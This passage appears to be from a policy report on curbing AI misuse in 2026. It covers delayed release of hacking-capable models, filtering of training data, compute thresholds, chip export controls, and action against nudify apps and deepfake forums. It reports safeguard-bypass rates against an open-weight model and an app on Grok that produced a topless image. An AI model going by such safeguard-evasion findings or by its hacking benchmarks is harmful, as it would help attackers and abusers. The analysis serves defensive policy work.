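In the same month as Anthropic's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking ability. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by June OpenAI had a special cyber version that beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, and had just made it more permissive. The article also notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. Anthropic's restraint therefore provided less protection than its model's abilities suggest.

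The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld its weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Vetted security partners tested the model during the delay. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions on use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

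GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. Only weeks earlier, the US government's testers at CAISI had given Kimi K3, then a new Chinese open-weight model, 32% on ExploitBench, according to the standards agency NIST. Z.ai reported GLM-5.3's score itself, so it may not be strictly comparable with Kimi K3's.

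The evidence suggests that other models now roughly match Mythos Preview, the April model. Fasano and colleagues write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, which means March or April if counted back from late October, when Epoch AI circulated the result.

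| Model | Restricted from | Comparable open weights | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Brown graduates' copy, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 months |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4½ months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 16 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GLM-5.3, late August 2026 | Under 5 months |

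"Comparable" is a judgement in every row, and a stricter standard would lengthen some of the delays. If the original developer had published its weights at once, the delay would have been zero, so the whole period counts as time gained compared with open release. The gain from a waiting list is much smaller when the alternative is selling access under supervision, which most companies do anyway.

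How much defenders achieved in 2026 depends on whether the flaws they found were fixed. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers. The ledger may lag behind the actual repairs, but defenders had clearly found flaws faster than maintainers fixed them.

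Even a finished fix creates a risk until users install it, because once published it shows attackers where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from published fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines the patch gap. If a head start produces thousands of fixes, they become dangerous if they are still spreading when a capable open-weight model comes out.

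Z.ai's two weeks were too short to change much outside the company. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that comparison, but testers at the UK's AISI had also found that safeguards on earlier open-weight models barely slowed them down.

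### Taking knowledge out of a model

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The company had noticed its models getting better at hacking as training continued, though it had not set out to teach them this. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in two later stages of training, one on general text and code and one on automatically scored practice tasks. Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

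Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so the effect is measurable. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts at making the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

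| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The uncut version improved on Kimi K3 by 57.2 points, and the cuts took back 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. They also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which sounds more impressive. What matters to an attacker is how many more attempts that means. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the chance p of succeeding on a single attempt would follow from

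1 − (1 − p)³ = share of tasks solved

This gives p = 0.54 for the uncut version and 0.43 for the released one. The released model would need between four and five attempts to do what the uncut one did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may now be unable to do some of them in any number of attempts. But for most tasks, the cuts probably mean only that an attacker needs a little more compute.

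The cuts hardly changed what was available to the public, because anyone who wanted an open-weight model for hacking could choose DeepSeek's, which did better on Moonshot's own test. But Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limit of what open models could do. The cuts did make a difference to that, since the uncut version would have been ahead of DeepSeek's model and the released one was behind it.

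Filtering has worked better in biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without documents on dangerous biology. Filtering added less than 1% to training compute. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and about as well on everything else. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material more than ten times as well as models that had received safeguards only after training. But they could still use dangerous information that a user gave them, so filtering gives little protection against someone who already has the right documents.

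Anthropic published more modest results the same month. Filtering out material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons cut the margin by which a model beat random guessing on harmful questions by a third, with no significant loss of useful abilities.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from language models as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to neighbouring subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and their largest filtered model was about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Their models were small by commercial standards, and it's uncertain whether the trend holds for frontier models.

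The biology results and Moonshot's probably differ for two reasons. First, dangerous virology is found in a fairly small and recognisable set of documents, while hacking draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers. Second, Moonshot started with a model that was already trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with further training, so it began with whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training.

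Models trained on genetic sequences are a harder case, because the dangerous data are also scientifically valuable. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, which it released openly in 2025. The model did badly on those viruses, so it is also less useful to people who study them for good reasons. People with enough skill and determination can undo safeguards on open weights, including gaps in the training data.

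Filtering training data is also useless when an unfiltered equivalent is already public. Stability AI removed most nude pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, but earlier versions had been available for three months, and people who wanted nudes kept using those. Filtering may still work in biology, but only until one capable developer publishes an unfiltered model.

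### Thresholds counted in training operations

Regulators can't easily measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists, but they can estimate how much computing went into it. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic. For most language models the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations.

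The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, around thirty times as many as GPT-3. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Crossing the threshold adds these duties but doesn't bar anyone from building or publishing a model. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-4 was probably the first model to cross it.

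| Model | Training operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About 3 × 10²³ | 1/30 |
| Stable Diffusion | Less than 2 × 10²³ | Less than 1/50 |
| Tom Cruise face swap | About 10²¹ at most | 1/10,000 |
| AlphaFold | About 10²⁰ | 1/100,000 |

The entries for Stable Diffusion and the face swap are upper limits, calculated from reported training hours and generous assumptions about card speed. A face swap on one consumer card uses even less compute. The tools behind sexual deepfakes all fall far below the threshold, as does AlphaFold. A 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but AlphaFold's training compute was still a thousand times below it. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

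A fixed compute threshold also covers less of the danger each year. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, close to what GPT-3 used. To keep covering it, regulators would have to cut the threshold by a factor of 27 over those three years. The existing limit works better for finding the few companies whose next model might do something new.

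A compute limit low enough to reach common misuse would have to cover hardware as modest as a high-end desktop computer. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computing needed to repeat past disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. A single older data-centre chip or high-end Apple desktop chip could meet most of the estimates. Ten of the older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could meet even the highest estimate.

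Puri then measured five ordinary uses, including transcribing customer service calls, filtering spam and predicting protein structures. Each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop even one of the campaigns would also stop all five ordinary uses.

The estimates don't cover whether the campaigns would succeed, and Puri accepts that models this small have not been fully proven capable of them. But people can already make fake nudes and clone voices on modest hardware, so this doubt matters little for those kinds of misuse.

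### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The main reason is its rivalry with China, though Puri notes that officials have also cited the danger of misuse, both from training models and from running them at scale.

Some chips have reached China despite export controls. Stewart reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 21,000 to 40,000 servers at $80,000 to $150,000 each. The mismatch fits known smuggling cases but doesn't prove that anyone smuggled these servers.

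The White House also accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. If he is right, a company can benefit from computing that another company paid for, and chip controls do nothing to prevent that.

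Chip controls can still matter even when some chips get past them. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Stewart). American companies would probably have bought most of it without any controls, so these figures don't measure the controls' effect, but they do make it plausible that Chinese developers are short of chips.

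That shortage affects misuse only indirectly. The best open-weight models for hacking in 2026 came from Chinese companies, so slowing those companies down could delay when a given ability becomes free to download. Nobody knows by how much, because there is no comparable case without export controls. The lag in hacking that AISI measured still shrank while the controls were in force.

Once a model's weights are public, export controls hardly affect people who misuse it. GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, take up 160 gigabytes, which would fit on eight top gaming cards. Toner uses nearly the same example, calling export controls useless for preventing anyone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about nine times as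 much memory. Few people could house that much hardware, but they could rent it.

### Whether the months are worth having

Toner opposes trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce forever, but she values the current practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents lag behind, because it leaves time to prepare defences. AISI makes the same case for hacking, describing the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. The 10,000 flaws found through Project Glasswing are the best evidence for this view, because some of them would otherwise still have been undiscovered when someone first used GLM-5.3 to search the same software.

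In autumn 2026, Britain's cybersecurity agency found attackers using weaknesses that were not new, months after the warnings of April and June, which supports the critics on one point. Many organisations had not dealt with those weaknesses despite having had time to. Some may have lacked staff or money. Others may have assumed that a model they couldn't use was not yet their problem, which is the complacency AISI has warned against. A longer delay would have helped them only if they had used the time differently.

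The stronger objection is that the benefits are shared unevenly. Pilz and colleagues expect the few companies that first reach a new capability to face less competition, or even hold a monopoly, until others catch up. When the capability is finding flaws in everybody's software, the company also chooses which defenders to trust with it, and may leave out a small hospital or a foreign utility. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open models let more people check old code that few security specialists look at, and that capabilities should spread gradually.

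The argument for open access works well for a hospital that can run a model and install the fixes. It is weaker for the many organisations that can do neither, because they face attackers' new tools without gaining much from their own. It barely applies to fake nudes, because no software fix would protect the girl in the photograph. In cybersecurity, a short delay with wide access for defenders would address much of the complaint about power, but Anthropic, a private company, decided in April 2026 how long the restriction should last and who would get access.

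## Whether friction can be restored after tools have spread

Withholding a model helps only until the public has an equivalent. People have been able to buy or copy tools for making fake nudes since 2019, so anyone who wants fewer such images now has to make the tools harder to find, pay for and use. In principle that could help a lot, because most customers of nudify services have neither the skill nor the hardware to make a fake themselves. Results so far have been poor. App stores removed dozens of apps at a time in 2026, but others remained, and other forums for sexual deepfakes grew busier after the largest one closed. The clearest success came when one company changed its own product.

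### Three rounds of app removals

Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps in their stores. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog on large technology companies, published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. The project searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tested the apps it found on AI-generated pictures of clothed women. It identified 64 apps that could undress the women, 38 of which were in both stores. Each company then removed about thirty.

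In April the Tech Transparency Project tested the top ten results for each of seven search terms in Apple's and Google's app stores. *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* reports that about 40% of the apps could show a woman nude or barely dressed. Both stores ran advertisements for some of these apps, and their autocomplete suggested further searches that led to more. Two apps from the January list now produced only pictures in bikinis, not nudes, so publicity had changed some apps as well as getting others removed.

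By June, the searches that had turned up nudify apps for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in March found none, but the Apple and Google stores had dealt only with apps that advertised what they did. In October, the Tech Transparency Project set up accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two of the four with parental controls (*How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify*, 2026). Both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but the boy could still reach 135 apps through other search terms, including "face swap" and "AI photo editor". Parental controls did not prevent this, because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps.

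| 2026 | Search | Apps able to undress women | Downloads of those apps | Removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Obvious terms, plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 55 on Google Play, 47 on the App Store | 705 million | Google 31, Apple 27 or 28 |
| April | 7 terms, top 10 results | 20 on Google Play, 18 on the App Store | 483 million | Google 7, Apple 15 |
| October | 14 terms, top 15 results | 135 in total | 5.5 billion | Some, number not given |

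The eightfold rise in the table between January and October doesn't show that the problem grew that much, because the October search was much broader and took in popular photo and video editors, which most people presumably use for innocent purposes. The 5.5 billion figure counts every download of those apps, whatever the purpose, so someone who installed three of them is counted three times. The number of people who made a fake nude is unknown but could still be large, since one download in a thousand would be 5.5 million downloads.

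Three days after the watchdog asked Apple for comment, the company announced new rules explicitly prohibiting apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightening an existing ban on hidden features. Google said it had suspended the offending apps and restricted related searches. But apps that the stores had removed still worked on the test phones. Removing an app stops new customers from getting it, but people who already have it can use it for as long as its operator keeps the service running.

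### Apps that do not look like nudify apps

An app store can easily block a word such as "nudify", but many of the remaining apps never use it. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, collected 420 apps by searching for "face swap" and tested the 155 that let a user combine any two pictures. Using AI-generated pictures, they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body. 70% of the apps did nothing to prevent this (80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's). None of the apps described itself as a nudify app.

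With so many unsafe apps on sale, removing some of them does very little. If a share u of face-swap apps has no filter and somebody tries them at random, the average number of attempts before one works is

1 / u

If 70% of the apps in a store are unsafe, a person choosing at random would need an average of 1.4 attempts to find one. Removing half of the unsafe apps would raise that only to about 1.9. Adding filters to that half instead would raise it to about 2.9, because the fixed apps would stay in the store and use up some of the person's attempts. Cutting the unsafe share to 5% would raise it to 20, which would put off many people, particularly since some apps charge before they do anything. The real friction would be lower, because people who read online lists of the "best" undressing apps wouldn't need to guess.

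Filtering is also a possible remedy, since 30% of the apps did block the nude pictures. Daffalla and colleagues want app stores and legislators to require such filters in every app of this kind. The filter has to examine the picture itself. Ding and Suresh point out that blocking forbidden words, a common safeguard on large image generators, can't work on a tool whose only input is a photograph.

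Some developers hide what their apps do. In November WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as language tutors, workout coaches and pet-portrait makers. According to Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit AI Forensics, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), each app, on installation, sent a server information about where the user had come from, and the server selected either the innocent version or a sexual deepfake generator. Clicking on a related Facebook or Instagram advertisement was apparently one trigger for the generator.

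*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports Apple's explanation that the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers had changed the content afterwards. Apple removed 19 of them. The October rule against hidden features covers this practice, but a reviewer who downloads the app directly from the store may see only the pet portraits. To catch it, Apple would have to reach the apps through their advertisements, as customers do, and keep checking after approval.

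The disguise also hinders the operators, because somebody who searches a store for a nudify app won't recognise one presented as a workout coach. The network therefore needed advertising to find customers. Meta says it banned the operator in 2025, but WIRED's findings a year later still included the advertisements.

### What happened after the largest site closed

The deepfake pornography site MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May 2025 after a company stopped providing it with an essential service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether these two events together reduced activity on three other sites.

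They needed an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so they used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section of a site, they took other pornographic sections of the same site and found the weighted average that had best matched its weekly activity before the events:

estimated posts = w1 × Y1 + w2 × Y2 + … + wn × Yn

Each Y is the number of posts in another section that week, and the weights w are never negative and add up to one. The apparent effect is the gap between the actual number of posts and this estimate after April 2025. To see how unusual that gap was, the researchers repeated the calculation for every other section as if the events had targeted it.

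| Section | Change in posts per week | Rank among all sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Three of the five sections became much busier than expected, and none showed a clear fall. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events mainly moved activity from one site to another. Their data make a large overall drop unlikely, but other causes could account for much of the rise. The rise on Website A began in mid-March, before either event, and 4chan had been offline for eleven days in April. The comparison sections contain ordinary pornography, so they can't show how much deepfake sections would have grown anyway as AI tools improved.

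The increases also look too large to have come only from people who had left MrDeepFakes. Its members had made about 48,700 posts between 2018 and the last count, an average of fewer than 200 a week. The increase on Website A alone was more than three times that average. Recent activity on MrDeepFakes may have been well above its average, but many of the new posts probably came from people who had never used it.

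Despite the closure of MrDeepFakes, traffic to the ten nudify websites that Indicator tracks was slightly higher in October 2025 than six months earlier. This is weak evidence about the closure's effect, because people used MrDeepFakes to trade and watch videos, and someone who wanted a fake nude of a classmate had little reason to go there.

### Model libraries, payments and advertising

Also in May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users responded by uploading more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, another library, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). That is about a seventh of the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. People may have saved others privately, but the public collection shrank, at least for a time.

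Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, looked for the ban's effects in 282,154 4chan comments from June to November 2025. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August. The researchers suggest that people were replacing what Civitai had removed, but their data start after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with earlier levels. One user complained of being unable to find models of two celebrities and said that people now had to make new ones privately. The ban had evidently restored some difficulty for anyone who couldn't make a model. It protected private individuals much less, since someone targeting a classmate was unlikely to find a ready-made model of her on Civitai even before the ban.

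Payment companies had influence over Civitai because it also had a lawful business to protect. Nudify operators have less to lose and more ways to get paid if payment companies refuse them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that, besides cryptocurrency, some accept Telegram's in-app currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruits people to take payments through their personal accounts. These methods are less convenient than a card and probably lose the operators some customers, but payment restrictions don't affect people who only want the free trial pictures.

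Meta bans advertisements for nudify tools, but Indicator found at least 9,156 such ads between 10 September 2025 and the end of the autumn. Better enforcement would hurt the disguised apps most, since they depend on advertising. It would affect the big websites less, since they get few of their visits from ads.

Unpaid promotion may be easier to reduce. On Reddit, two-thirds of the users who mentioned a nudify app also posted a referral link, which typically earns them credits. In October 2025 the most-mentioned app changed its terms to let it cancel rewards and take back credits. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of the app then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints. Some promoters switched to other apps. The data cover only promotion, so use of the app may have fallen by less.

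### Laws against sharing, making and supplying

The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025, but platforms had another year to set up procedures for removing images that victims report, so the 2025 forum data can't show whether those procedures work. The Act also doesn't cover people who build the tools, teach others to use them, or make a fake without publishing it.

Under British law, creating an intimate fake of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has been an offence since 6 February 2026. The Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to supply a nudify tool and gives platforms 48 hours to take down reported images. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue considers it too early to judge the effect.

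An older British rule gives some idea of how foreign operators may respond. Since July 2025, pornographic sites have had to check the ages of visitors from the United Kingdom. Eight months later, almost none of the nudify sites that British users could reach checked ages. Prosecutors and victims who want to sue also have to find the operator first. Four-fifths of the 181 sites in the Institute's survey hide their owners' names in the domain register. The Institute could identify only 14 companies behind them, and none was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules.

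People who use the tools may be easier to deter than people who sell them. On 4chan, some long-standing members said they had moved their more extreme images to encrypted groups because of American law, while others noted that nobody seemed to have been arrested. The threat of prosecution led experienced members to share their images elsewhere, but they kept making them. A teenager with more to lose and no such groups to join might stop, though no published data compare teenagers' behaviour before and after a law.

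### Casual users and determined ones

Distribution controls can do little about somebody who already has the software. Cui and colleagues report that 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have, is enough for a common image model, and that 24 gigabytes is enough for video. Three-quarters of the requests for resources that Medeiros and colleagues found on 4chan were for tools to run independently. Skill also still spreads from person to person. Among users who posted under a name, 71 began posting their own fakes during the study, and 40 of them had earlier exchanged messages with somebody who gave instructions. Without the same figure for users who never started, this doesn't prove that the teaching led them to start.

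Most users of hosted services are in a different position. Suppose a share s of all users depends on hosted services, and a share m of those people find another service when theirs disappears. If everyone else carries on as before, total use falls by

s × (1 − m)

If 90% of use depends on services (s = 90%), removing every service at once would cut use by up to 90%. But if services disappear a few at a time and nine in ten customers find another, use falls by only 9%. Removing services therefore causes a large drop only if customers lack the skill to manage without one and can't find a replacement.

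Volunteers could replace only a tiny part of what the services supply. The busy part of 4chan that Cui and colleagues studied produced about 590 fakes a day, or fewer than 18,000 a month, while nudify websites have about 40 million visitors a month. In the other 4chan threads, Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for a picture got one. Their software misses many replies, so the true rate is probably higher, but most people who asked seem to have received nothing.

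X's restriction of Grok's image editing is the best evidence that casual users can be stopped. The Institute counted over 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came between late December and 11 January, as X was restricting the feature, and the number had fallen to about 15,000 in March. Some of that decline would have happened anyway as news coverage faded. Some users may also have moved to nudify sites, but no study tracked them. Even so, the pictures had been appearing under women's own posts, and a user of a separate website can't put them there just by typing a few words.

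Even this restriction did not stop every app that ran on Grok. When the Tech Transparency Project ran tests for its April report, Grok's own apps blocked every request to undress someone, but an unrelated chat app that ran on Grok produced a topless picture on request. Its developer said he had not known this was possible, and he tightened the settings.

Nobody has yet removed enough hosted services at once to test the larger claim. Doing so may be feasible for websites, because two companies handle delivery or hosting for nearly three-quarters of the 181 sites. The Institute expects that operators would move quickly to other suppliers, so many companies would have to refuse them service for a long time. Losing one service provider was enough to close a single site, MrDeepFakes, which was still closed a year later.
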